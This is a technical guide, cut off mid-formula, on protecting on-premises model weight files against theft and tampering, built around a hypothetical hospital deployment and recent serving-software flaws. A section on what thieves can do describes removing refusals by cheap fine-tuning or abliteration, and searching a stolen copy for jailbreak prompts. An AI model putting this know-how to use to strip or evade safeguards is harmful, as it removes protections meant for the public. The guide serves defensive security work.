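# Protecting model weights on on-premises servers against theft and tampering

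## Weight files, on-premises serving, and the two threats

Model weights are the numbers that a machine-learning model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them and computes every answer using these numbers and the user's text. Anyone who has the weights and compatible software can run the model without help from the people who trained it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, describes weights as a particularly critical component to protect, because producing them takes costly computing time, collected and possibly sensitive data, and research.

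On-premises serving means running a model for users on machines at the organisation's own site, whoever administers them. It puts the weights within reach of the organisation's staff, its contractors and anyone who breaks into its network. Shostack + Friends' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* lists calling somebody else's model over the internet as one of three ways to run a language model. An organisation that only does this holds no weights. An organisation that trains a model, or operates one that somebody else trained, usually has the weights on its own disks as ordinary files.

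Someone with access to an ordinary file can copy or change it. If the file holds a model's weights, the organisation could lose the model's secrecy, or no longer be sure that its staff are consulting the model it approved. A control that stops copying may do nothing about changes, so it helps to decide which loss matters before choosing any control.

### From storage to the graphics processor

The weights of a large model usually fill several files of a few gigabytes each. They come with a configuration file, which gives the number and shape of the model's layers; a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes; and templates, which arrange instructions and user text into the format the model expects. Together, these files make up a weight artifact. The small files need as much protection against tampering as the large ones. A template of a few kilobytes can contain instructions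 that the model reads at the start of every conversation, so editing it changes the model's behaviour without altering the weights.

Some formats can also carry program code. One is pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain commands that the computer executes as it opens the file, and the model may still work normally afterwards. Pickle is the example in *Embed Malware*, an entry in ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels.

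The size of the weight files follows from how many weights the model has and how many bytes each one takes up:

- 70 billion weights × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB
- 70 billion weights × ½ byte = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB

Models fresh from training commonly store each weight in two bytes (16 bits). Quantization, a form of compression, can reduce this to half a byte (4 bits) by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, with some loss of quality. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because they also store a scale for each group of weights. SitePoint's *How to Secure a Local LLM Deployment* gives the same range, 35 to 140 GB, for models of this size. The smaller figure matters to a defender because a thief can quantize a model before taking it and still have a working copy.

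To start the model, the serving program reads the weight files from storage into main memory, then copies them into the memory of the GPUs, the graphics processors that do the model's arithmetic. A 140 GB model needs at least two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. After loading, the weights are in both storage and GPU memory, and often still in main memory, because operating systems tend to keep recently read file data there.

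The path from storage to GPU memory matters for both theft and tampering. Storage encryption protects the weights only while they are on the storage. GPUs cannot calculate with encrypted numbers, so something on the server has to decrypt the weights on the way, and from then on an administrator of that server can usually access them. A running model uses the copy in GPU memory, so changes to the stored file don't affect users until a server next loads it, which may be at a restart weeks later. An investigator who starts with the logs from the day the answers went wrong can easily miss the day the file was changed.

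### Whose weights, and secret from whom

Organisations run three sorts of model on their own machines, and they have different things at stake in each.

A downloaded open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, only needs protecting against tampering. Nobody needs to break in to obtain a public file, and OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* makes an exception for public models in its entry on theft for this reason. The organisation still needs to know that its copy is genuine, because other people may have modified or repackaged the model on its way from the developer. In a joint paper summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that testing a model's behaviour cannot establish what the file is. They advise using a cryptographic signature to confirm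 that the file received matches the file published, and recording a model without a signature as an open risk.

An organisation that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data produces new weights that nobody else has, so it now needs to protect their secrecy as well as their integrity. SitePoint puts the cost of retraining or licensing a model of this class at up to six figures. An organisation with confidential records may worry more about exposing them than about the money, because a thief can sometimes recover pieces of the training data from the weights. OWASP points out that an attacker can also practise on a stolen copy, trying hostile inputs without the limits and detection that surround the live service.

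A vendor's proprietary model on a customer's site is the hardest of the three, because the vendor wants to keep the weights secret from the customer too. A customer who copied them could keep using the model without paying, which is the harm that MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* describes. The vendor must therefore guard against the customer's administrators, who are the defenders in the other cases. File permissions are of little use because those administrators set them. The vendor has to rely on hardware that shields memory from the administrators and provides signed evidence of what it is running (attestation) before it receives any decryption key. The customer still has an interest in the file's integrity, but must trust the file without being allowed to inspect it.

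The cases overlap when a customer fine-tunes a vendor's model, because the resulting file holds both the vendor's secrets and the customer's.

### STRIDE, and why exfiltration is not one of its categories

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. Designers go through a system part by part and ask whether each threat applies. A chart by Adam Shostack, who helped product teams at Microsoft with this work, pairs each threat with the property it violates. Spoofing (posing as someone else) violates authentication, tampering (modifying data or code) violates integrity, and repudiation (denying an action) violates non-repudiation. Information disclosure (exposing data to someone not authorised to see them) violates confidentiality, denial of service violates availability, and elevation of privilege (gaining capabilities without permission) violates authorisation.

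Tampering and information disclosure harm the weight files directly. Spoofing and elevation of privilege are mostly ways to reach the files. For example, an intruder might log in with the serving program's password or give an ordinary account administrator rights. Repudiation becomes a problem after the files are copied. If five people share one administrator account, each can deny having made the copy. Deleting the files is both denial of service and an unauthorised change.

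Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) defines tampering as the unauthorised ability to change something and information disclosure as the unauthorised ability to view it. On this reading, a model folder that every employee can open is an information disclosure threat even if no one has ever copied it.

Filesystem exfiltration is an event in which someone copies files out of the place where they should stay, for example by running a command or plugging in a drive. Information disclosure and tampering are categories of threat, each defined by the security property that the owner loses. Exfiltrating weights counts as information disclosure rather than tampering because the thief reads the data without permission but leaves it unchanged.

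Exfiltration and disclosure do not always happen together, though. An intruder who reads the weights on the hospital's or bank's own server and runs the model there has caused disclosure without exfiltration. An engineer who is authorized to read the files and takes them home on a drive has exfiltrated them, but disclosure happens only once somebody else can open the drive.

On a file server, read access permits theft and write access permits tampering, and an administrator can grant them separately. A backup program needs to read the model folder but not write to it, while a release process that delivers new versions may only need to write. One over-broad share often grants both because whoever set it up gave a whole group full control of the folder to avoid further access requests. According to SitePoint, a thief then needs only access to the file system and a USB drive or a network connection.

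SitePoint recommends that serving machines mount the model folder read-only, so that even an intruder who has taken over the serving program cannot modify the weights. This is sound advice against tampering, but it does not prevent theft, because the intruder can still read and copy the files. On Linux, a user with permission to write to a folder can generally replace the files in it, even read-only ones, so an auditor who checks only the files' own permissions can miss a way to tamper with the weights.

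Theft alone changes nothing on the victim's server. The weight files stay the same and the model gives the same answers, so an integrity check, which compares the files with a record of their original content, will not reveal the theft.

Suppose the thief retrains the stolen copy on another machine, for instance to remove its refusals. The owner's files are still intact, so any harm from the retrained copy, however serious, counts as a result of the disclosure. It becomes tampering if the thief puts the altered copy back on the owner's storage or passes it off as genuine, say by sending it to a sister site as the latest release. Staff there would then run an altered model they believe is genuine, and the false claim about who sent it would also be spoofing.

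### The example deployment

A hypothetical hospital group has fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on its own clinical documents and serves it to staff on its own premises. The fine-tuned model takes up 140 GB. The group also has a 0.4 GB adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger base model. Both are on one storage system that four GPU servers share.

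All four servers read the same files, so one altered file can reach all of them. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* describes the same risk for any registry or data store from which many systems fetch their models. The adapter is 350 times smaller than the base model, so it is far easier to steal unnoticed, and anyone who replaces it changes every answer that depends on it.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says a well-written threat describes who acts, what they need beforehand, what they do and how the owner is affected. The threats to the hospital's files are described this way below.

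| Who could act | Access needed | Property lost | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member who copies the model folder | Read permission on the share | Confidentiality | Read permission for the serving account only |
| Staff member or script that replaces a file | Write permission on the file or its folder | Integrity | Write permission for the release process only; signature check before loading |
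| Intruder in control of the serving program | The program's own rights to files and memory | Confidentiality; integrity too if the folder is writable | Read-only mount; limits on outgoing connections |
| Thief who takes a disk or a backup | Physical access or access to backups | Confidentiality | Encryption, with the key held elsewhere |
| Storage administrator | Every stored file | Confidentiality and integrity | Encryption before files reach the storage; signature check |
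| Administrator of a GPU server | Files, keys in use, memory | Confidentiality and integrity | Approval by two people; logs held on another system |
| Outsider who alters the open-weight model before the hospital downloads it | Control of a download source | Integrity | Check of the publisher's signature before fine-tuning |
| User who imitates the model from its answers | Ordinary use of the service | Confidentiality, in part | Limits on queries |

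The table includes the outsider even though the hospital now runs its own fine-tune, because organisations commonly fine-tune an open base model. An attacker who compromises that base can reach the fine-tuned version through it, which is the route in MITRE's *Model*. For contrast, the table also includes the user who imitates the model, since that person never accesses a file and file controls do not affect them.

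The GPU server's administrator is the most difficult entry. SitePoint recommends that no human account be able to read the weight folder directly in production. That rules out direct access for ordinary staff, but somebody has to administer the machine. The NSA and its partners recommend limiting access to weights to a set of privileged users under two-person control, so that none of them can act alone. A hospital group with two infrastructure engineers, one of them on leave, would struggle to do this.

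The table has no column for likelihood because the hospital would have little to base the figures on. Shostack + Friends complain, with some justification, that some AI guidance asks readers to estimate what an attacker will probably do when those readers know no more than its writers. The hospital can, however, find out who has access.

### What encryption, signing and access restriction each answer

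A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file's bytes. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm that the key holder approved exactly those bytes. Encryption turns a file into bytes that are useless to anyone without the decryption key.

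| Control | Against information disclosure | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes, while the thief lacks the key | Mostly no |
| Signing, with a check before loading | No | Yes: the check reveals the change and stops the load |
| Access restriction | Yes, until an administrator account falls | Yes, until an administrator account falls |

The NSA and its partners suggest encrypting safetensors files to protect integrity as well as confidentiality, and OWASP lists encryption alongside access control and checksums as a way to keep a running system's model intact. Authenticated encryption does detect changes, but it is unsafe to assume that ordinary disk encryption does. Once the storage system has unlocked the disk, anyone with write permission can save an altered weight file to it, and the system will encrypt the altered version. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* provides a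 safer basis for planning, with hashes and signatures to detect tampering, and confidential computing (processor-protected memory) to reduce unauthorised access while the model is running.

Signing does not prevent anyone from reading or changing the weights. It helps detect a change only if a program checks the signature, and the hospital still needs a good copy to restore.

Restricting access protects against both theft and tampering because a person who cannot reach the files can neither copy nor alter them. But someone who gains full administrator control of a GPU server can override the file permissions, read the decrypted weights from memory and switch off the signature check, so all three controls fail on that machine. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping keys and logs on systems that the server's administrator does not control, but it cannot eliminate the risk on ordinary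 hardware.

### How OWASP and MITRE ATLAS class the same events

Audit reports and risk registers often use OWASP or ATLAS categories, which do not correspond exactly to those in STRIDE.

OWASP's 2023-24 list of ten risks for applications built on language models included a separate entry for theft, *LLM10: Model Theft*, which covered a break-in to the model repository, a leak by a disgruntled employee and the imitation of a model from its answers. The 2025 edition dropped the entry, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records. Parts of it moved into *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which is about excessive use of a model and treats theft mostly as extraction through queries. That entry still lists access control on model repositories, as the thirteenth of fifteen countermeasures.

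OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its top 10 risks for LLM applications in August 2026. Model theft is not among the ten headings listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The list covers altered files well. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, the Supply Chain entry includes third-party models and adapters, and Data and Model Poisoning includes corrupted model artifacts. The nearest heading for a copied weight file is Sensitive Information Disclosure, although HackerDNA describes it mainly in terms of data that leak through a model's answers, logs and tool calls. The hospital would do better to enter weight theft in its register under its own name than to look for an OWASP entry that fits.

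The missing heading also isn't evidence that theft is rare. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the list ranks risks to applications, and its scores are based three quarters on community votes and one quarter on recorded incidents. A risk to stored files could easily be serious for one hospital and still miss the top ten.

OWASP's separate guide to AI threats suits on-premises serving better. It has one entry, with its own controls, for "direct runtime model leak", where someone breaks into a live system and takes the parameters, and another, also with its own controls, for "direct runtime model poisoning", where someone alters them. But OWASP sorts the guide by where an attack takes place rather than by its effect, so model theft appears in three parts: theft from the live system, theft during development, and extraction through normal use.

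ATLAS has a separate entry for each step an attacker takes, so a single theft can fall under several. MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* (AML.T0035) covers gathering the files. *Exfiltration via Cyber Means* (AML.T0025), as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, covers transferring them out by conventional means, and the intellectual property entry (AML.T0048.004) covers the economic harm to the owner. For tampering, MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* (AML.T0018) includes changed weights, changed architecture and embedded malware. MITRE stresses that such a change gives the attacker a lasting foothold in the system.

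These finer divisions show where STRIDE is too coarse. Under STRIDE, copying a weight file and imitating the model through thousands of queries are both information disclosure; Sophos puts extraction by queries in that category. But the two attacks need different defenses, such as file permissions against copying and query limits against imitation. MITRE's ATLAS separates them, listing extraction by queries under *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* (AML.T0024). STRIDE's tampering category is just as broad. It includes both a slight adjustment to the weights that makes the model give bad advice and a pickle file that runs an intruder's commands on the server. The pickle attack is also elevation of privilege, and preventing it calls for a safer file format.

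STRIDE also gives little help in deciding whose authority counts. The administrator at a vendor's customer has full authorisation on the machine but none from the vendor to read the weights, so reading them is routine maintenance to the customer but disclosure to the vendor. Microsoft itself warns that the checklist does not replace thinking like an attacker and may miss design flaws. For weight files, analysts can address these gaps by using STRIDE to name the property lost and recording beside it who the actor is, what access they need and whose permission they lack.

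## Find every copy of the weights and every way to reach it

Training, releasing and running the hospital group's model leave copies outside shared storage, although the group thinks of the model as one set of files there. Permissions on the shared folder don't protect those other copies, and a thief can take whichever copy is easiest to reach. An altered copy does harm only if a server loads it or somebody later restores it. Because copies can be stolen or altered, the inventory records who can read each one and who can write to it.

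### Searching for the files

1. Ask the people who downloaded, trained and released the model to name every machine and storage system it passed through, including their own workstations.
2. Search those systems for weight files by type, size and hash.
3. For each copy, list the accounts that can read it and the accounts that can write to it. Test the list by trying both from an ordinary staff account.
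4. Name an owner for each copy, and decide whether to keep it or delete it.

Every search method misses some copies, so it is worth running all three of the searches below and also asking people what copies they have. Searching by hash finds an exact copy under any file name, but misses a quantized copy because its hash is different. Searching for files above 1 GB finds most of the base model but misses the 0.4 GB adapter. Searching for file extensions such as .safetensors, .gguf and .pt finds the adapter, unless somebody has renamed it or packed it into an archive.

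The table covers an artifact's life from download or training to hardware disposal. Access varies between sites, so the middle columns give only the usual starting point.

| Place | Who can usually read it | Who can usually write to it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registry | Data scientists, build accounts | Release process, registry administrators | Export the access list |
| Training checkpoints | Every user of the training machines | Training jobs, administrators | Search scratch storage for large folders |
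| Conversion and quantization outputs | Whoever ran the conversion | The same person | Search workstations by file type |
| Shared storage | Serving account, storage administrators, any group on the share | Release process, storage administrators, often the same groups | List permissions with nested groups expanded |
| Local cache on a server | Server administrators, the downloading account | The same accounts | Search cache folders on every server |
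| Container image layers | Anyone who can download the image | Anyone who can publish the image | List the files in each layer |
| Backups and snapshots | Backup operators, anyone who can restore files | Backup administrators | Search the backup catalogue |
| Swap and crash dumps | Server administrators, suppliers who receive dumps | Server administrators | Check swap settings and dump folders |
| Main memory | Server administrators, the serving program | The same | List accounts with administrator or debugging rights |
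| GPU memory | Server administrators, the serving program | The same, and callers of weight-update functions | List the processes that hold GPU memory |
| Discarded drives | Whoever has the drive | Nobody, unless the drive returns to use | Match serial numbers to destruction records |

Checkpoints are snapshots that let a training job resume after a failure. In a common set-up, each one stores 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight in 16-bit form, and 12 for a more precise copy and the running averages that the training method uses. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights is therefore 980 GB. A thief needs only the 16-bit weights, which take up 140 GB, and those from a checkpoint near the end of training work almost as well as the released model.

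A container image can include model weights that don't appear in the finished container. A container is a packaged program that has its own files but shares the host machine's operating system kernel. Each step in building its image adds a layer. If a developer copies an adapter in at one step and deletes it at the next, the finished container doesn't show the adapter, but anyone who downloads the image can extract it from the earlier layer.

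Weights can end up in swap, the disk space that the operating system uses when main memory runs short. Linux normally drops cached file data instead of swapping it, because it can read the file again, but it may swap out a serving program's own buffers. A crash dump, which saves a program's memory for debugging, can also contain weights. Administrators sometimes send dumps to a software supplier without thinking of them as model files.

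A GPU server's local drive may hold a complete copy of the weights in its cache, so a failed drive returned to the manufacturer under warranty may still contain the whole model. A drive from a large storage array usually holds only fragments of each file, because the array spreads files over many drives.

### Weights in memory

A server holds the model unencrypted in GPU memory while the service runs. According to *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), an attacker with a raw copy of that memory can work out where each layer begins and recover the weights, because serving programs place them in large continuous blocks and read them in a predictable order. The paper also cites an earlier attack that rebuilt a neural network without loss by observing only the traffic between the main processor and the GPU.

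Jain and colleagues are concerned with rented hardware in somebody else's data centre. At the hospital's own site, the attacker they describe would need physical access to a server or control of equipment connected to it. The hospital's administrator accounts are a greater risk, since anyone using one can read memory with ordinary debugging tools. The defence Jain and colleagues propose, scrambling the layout of the weights in memory, explicitly excludes an attacker who controls the host's operating system.

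Restarting the serving program does not always clear the weights from GPU memory. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) introduces a separate process for SGLang, an open-source serving program, that keeps the weights in GPU memory and shares them with each new instance of the program. This process cut loading time for one very large model from about 495 seconds to 0.63, so administrators have good reason to use it. The inventory should list it separately because it can hold the weights after the serving program stops. After a restart, the server may also still be running weights it loaded weeks ago, even if the file on disk has since changed.

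Someone can also change the weights in memory without changing the stored file. SGLang's documentation describes functions that load new weights into a running server. Some training methods need these functions after every step, but a hospital's production server doesn't need them. Anyone who can call these functions can replace the model that staff are consulting, and a hash check of the stored files will still pass.

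### Staff, stolen passwords and customers' copies

Most people who can reach the weights never asked for access. For example, a storage administrator grants a project group access to a share, the group later absorbs another group, and nobody removes either group's access when the project ends. Three group names on an access list may represent hundreds of people, so the inventory should count the people in each group.

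An intruder with a stolen password can reach everything its owner can. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that intruders with internal credentials reached partly built models at Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company. Service accounts deserve the same attention as staff accounts, because a backup program's password may sit in a script for years and gives access to every file the program copies.

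An insider can quickly copy the weights to removable media. With a USB drive that writes 400 MB a second, copying the hospital's 140 GB model takes about six minutes, a 35 GB quantized version takes a minute and a half, and the adapter takes one second.

The inventory should also include copies held by other organisations. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an older Mistral model. Other users had already downloaded the files.

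The leak happened on the customer's side, where Mistral's file permissions had no effect. The watermark may help an owner recognise a leaked copy, but it cannot stop anyone from running one. An organisation that lends its weights to a partner should at least record which version it sent, in what form, and who at the partner can open it.

### Management interfaces without a login

Many serving programs have functions for loading, copying and deleting models, and anyone who can reach the server over the network may be able to call them.

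Oligo Security's *More Models, More ProbLLMs*, published in October 2024, describes six problems in Ollama, a popular program for running models on local hardware. Ollama's maintainers accepted four and disputed the two that matter most for weights. By default, a caller without a password could make the server send its stored models to a machine of the caller's choice, or make it fetch a model from an untrusted source. The first lets an attacker steal the weights, and the second gives them a way to introduce an altered model.

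Ollama's maintainers answered that operators should filter which functions users can reach. Oligo Security objected that Ollama offered every function on the same network port by default and that many operators did not know they had to filter them. Oligo's argument is stronger, because an unsafe default persists wherever nobody knows about it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, about a later flaw, reports that the functions for creating and sending models still lack authentication in Ollama's own distribution.

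That later flaw leaked the contents of Ollama's memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) lists users' prompts, system prompts and access keys among the data an attacker could extract through the open sending function. Ollama fixed the leak in version 0.17.1, but the release notes of 25 February did not mark it as a security update (NewMaxx, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, 2026), so many operators never knew they should upgrade. The fix checks the size of uploaded model data, but operators still have to put a login in front of the server.

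In July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described six flaws in SGLang. One lets a remote attacker copy all the weights through a function meant for sending them between GPUs, if the operator has not set an API key (the password that programs send with each request). Setting only the administrator's key does not solve the problem, because another flaw then lets anyone obtain API keys by requesting them.

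CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15978* lists a fix after that version, but Wiz generated the page with AI, so an administrator should confirm the fix in SGLang's own advisory.

### Flaws in serving software and containers

A serving program must be able to read the weights, so an attacker who can run code inside it can read them too. The attacker can also replace the stored files if the program has permission to write to them. Even with a read-only mount, the attacker can change the copy in memory.

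CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes two flaws that let an attacker run code and a third that lets an attacker write files wherever the server process has write access. All three work only if SGLang's multimodal generation mode is switched on.

Sometimes an attacker can get in through the model's own files. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* describes another SGLang flaw, which allowed a malicious chat template to run code on the server. Using safetensors files would not have prevented this, because the template is a separate text file. Someone who could tamper only with that file could use it to read the weights.

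vLLM, another widely used serving program, had a related weakness. Its operators can forbid it to run program code that comes with a downloaded model, but NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that two of its model files ignored that setting. A separate flaw, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), let an attacker run code by sending a malicious video address to a server with a video model. Orca Security knew of no confirmed exploitation when it wrote about the flaw. A server that runs only a text model is outside its reach.

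Switching to another serving program may not remove a flaw. Oligo researchers found nearly the same unsafe use of pickle in several of these programs, and traced some cases to developers copying code between projects. When The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) was published, NVIDIA had fixed TensorRT-LLM, vLLM had changed its default engine, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

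NVIDIA's Triton is a serving program that runs models from many frameworks. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, from August 2025, describes a chain of flaws that could give an attacker full control of the server without a login, starting from an error message that revealed too much. Wiz lists stolen models and manipulated answers among the consequences. The next month, GCVE (2025) recorded another Triton flaw, in the functions that manage models, that could lead to both disclosure and tampering.

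Container escapes give an attacker more access, because they give control of the host machine. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to GPUs, and Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* showed in July 2025 that a malicious container image could use it to gain full administrator rights on the host. An attacker could then steal or alter every model on the machine. This can happen even if the server can't be reached from the internet, as long as somebody inside runs a malicious image. Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between workloads, which is good advice for a hospital that runs experimental software on the same machine as its clinical model.

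The next table sets out what each flaw exposes. CVE numbers identify publicly recorded flaws, so an administrator can look up later changes.

| Component and flaw | Access gained | Effect on weights | First fixed version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, open management functions | Sending and fetching models | Read and replace | None: the operator must add a login | Oligo Security, Red Hat |
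| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | Contents of memory | Cyera reports prompts and keys | 0.17.1 | Cyera |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-15978 | Transfer of the whole model | Read | After 0.5.15; confirm with SGLang | CERT/CC, Wiz |
| SGLang, multimodal mode, May 2026 | Running code, writing files | Read; replace if writable | None at publication | CERT/CC |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | Running code | Read; replace if writable | 0.5.11 | Wiz |
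| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Running code | Read; replace if writable | 0.14.1 | Orca Security |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-27893 | Running code | Read; replace if writable | 0.18.0 | NVD |
| Triton, CVE-2025-23319 and two others | Control of the server | Read; replace if writable | 25.07 | Wiz |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Control of the host | Read and replace | 1.17.8 | Wiz |

Attackers can also reach weights through machines that don't store them. A gateway passes users' requests to models and often stores the keys for doing so. Check Point found that anyone with an account on a vulnerable installation of LiteLLM, a common gateway, could take it over, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM*. Version 1.83.9 fixed the flaws. Engineers' workstations are another route. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability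 Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reported that two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater, still unpatched that May, together let an attacker run code persistently.

### Exposed servers and what intruders take from them

Oligo counted about 10,000 internet addresses running Ollama in 2024, and Cyera put the number of exposed servers at about 300,000 in May 2026. The two companies may have counted differently, so the thirtyfold rise is only a rough guide. The Hacker News wrote that the memory leak probably affected more than 300,000 servers, but that figure assumes that no exposed server had installed the fix, which had been available for ten weeks. Neither count shows how many servers hold private weights rather than public models, whose weights are not secret. Both counts also leave out servers behind a firewall, which an intruder on the office network may be able to reach just as easily.

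The intruders that researchers have observed mostly want computing time. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them searches for model services, attempts with stolen keys and probes for configuration files. One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an attack agent, expecting the owner's model to plan break-ins at the owner's expense.

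A thief with a stolen key can use a model without copying its weights. Wiz counted at least 14 AI development and hosting platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In one case Wiz traced, somebody tested a company's key within 30 minutes of obtaining it, then four days later made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. That case and a second one cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

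CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access (CVE-2026-48746)* describes a flaw that let outsiders use a model without its API key in vLLM versions before 0.22.0. An outsider can collect answers to imitate the model, and the owner pays for the extra computing, but the flaw gives no access to the weight files.

According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in SGLang in November 2026 to run code on one of NEAR AI's model servers and could have watched users' requests there, including confidential ones. NEAR AI was using confidential computing, but the attacker's code ran inside the protected environment. The Block reports that account details were stolen and reports no theft of weights, though code running inside that environment could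 normally read the weights.

The small number of reported weight thefts should not reassure the hospital much. Victims are less likely to notice and report a copied file than stolen computing time, which shows up as a bill or a slow service.

### The hospital's completed inventory

The hospital group initially knew of one location for its fine-tuned model and adapter, which together take up 140.4 GB. Its search produced the following list of hypothetical findings.

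| Copy | Size | Who can read it | Who can write to it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model in the registry | 140 GB | All data staff | Release process, registry administrator | Keep; guard against tampering |
| Fine-tuned model and adapter in the registry | 140.4 GB | Two engineers, release process | Release process, registry administrator | Keep |
| Live files on shared storage | 140.4 GB | Serving account, storage administrators, 60 people in an old project group | Release process, storage administrators, the same 60 people | Keep; remove the group |
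| Two training checkpoints | 980 GB each | All 25 users of the training machine | The same 25 users | Delete |
| 4-bit test version on a workstation | 35 GB | One engineer, desktop support | The same people | Delete |
| Adapter in an old container image layer | 0.4 GB | Everyone who can download the image | Build process | Rebuild the image; delete the old one |
| Caches on two GPU servers | 140.4 GB each | Server administrators | Server administrators | Delete |
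| Fourteen nightly backups | 140.4 GB each before compression | Backup operators | Backup administrators | Keep; encrypt |
| Crash dump on one GPU server | 60 GB, contents uncertain | Server administrators | Server administrators | Delete after debugging |
| Main and GPU memory of four servers | At least 140.4 GB each | Server administrators, serving program | The same | Keep; limit administrator access |
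| Two failed server drives in a storeroom | Up to 140.4 GB each | Anyone with the storeroom key | Nobody in practice | Destroy |

The old project group is the most urgent finding, because 60 people can steal the live model and replace it for all four servers. The adapter in the image layer comes next, because the hospital's software suppliers can download the image.

The hospital also records the version of its serving software for each server. It runs a text-only model on vLLM 0.19, which has the fixes for the two code-execution flaws but not the one for the API key bypass. Upgrading to 0.22.0 or later would stop people from using the model without a key, but it would do nothing about the project group.

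The hospital loses little by deleting or destroying six of the eleven listed items, but it must also check whether backups of the workstation and the training machine contain the same files. The next release will probably create new checkpoints, test versions and images, so the engineer who approves a release repeats the search before closing the job.

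## Estimate the damage from a stolen copy and from an altered one

Now that the hospital group knows who can read and who can write to each of its files, it needs to estimate the damage from a theft or a change to decide which permissions to fix first. The damage from a stolen copy is whatever its contents are worth to a thief, plus any harm to the people described in its training data. The damage from an altered copy depends on how many people rely on its answers and how long the change goes unnoticed.

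### What a thief can do with the model

A thief can run the stolen model without paying for its training. The hospital still has its own copy and doesn't sell access to it, so it loses little this way, but a vendor could lose customers.

The thief also runs the model where its developer can't see it or ban its users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts it found using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the systems Claude runs on.

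Anyone who holds the weights can also cheaply remove the model's refusals. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, fine-tuning on a single graphics card for less than $200 cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1%. Another method, abliteration, needs no training data and subtracts the pattern in the weights that produces refusals. Researchers have demonstrated it even on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

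The article also reports a test in which Tech Against Terrorism sent harmful requests to 27 models. Overall, the models refused 57% of the requests outright. Two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These rates don't measure the quality of the answers, and the article notes that models stripped of their safeguards can perform measurably worse than the originals.

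A thief who removes the refusals from the hospital's model adds little to the damage, because anyone who wants an unrestricted model of this size can already download one. CBS News searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals have been removed, and found more than 8,000 models. Theft of a vendor's proprietary model could do more damage, because the model's refusals and the vendor's monitoring may be all that keeps a dangerous capability from the public.

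A thief can also use the copy to prepare attacks on the original. With the weights, a program can calculate how each change to a prompt raises or lowers the chance of a forbidden answer, and search until it finds a prompt that works. CBS News describes how the security company Mindgard spent a week trying to break the restrictions of another Kimi model, and points out that this could happen to an open-weight model without its developer knowing. An attack that works on the stolen copy may still fail on the live service if the hospital filters requests or answers, so those filters matter more after a theft.

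### Recovering the training data

The hospital's largest loss from a stolen copy could be patient information. A model can memorise passages of its training text, and someone with the weights can sometimes make it reproduce them.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how often this happens with 14 models and 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, taking passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

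- probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

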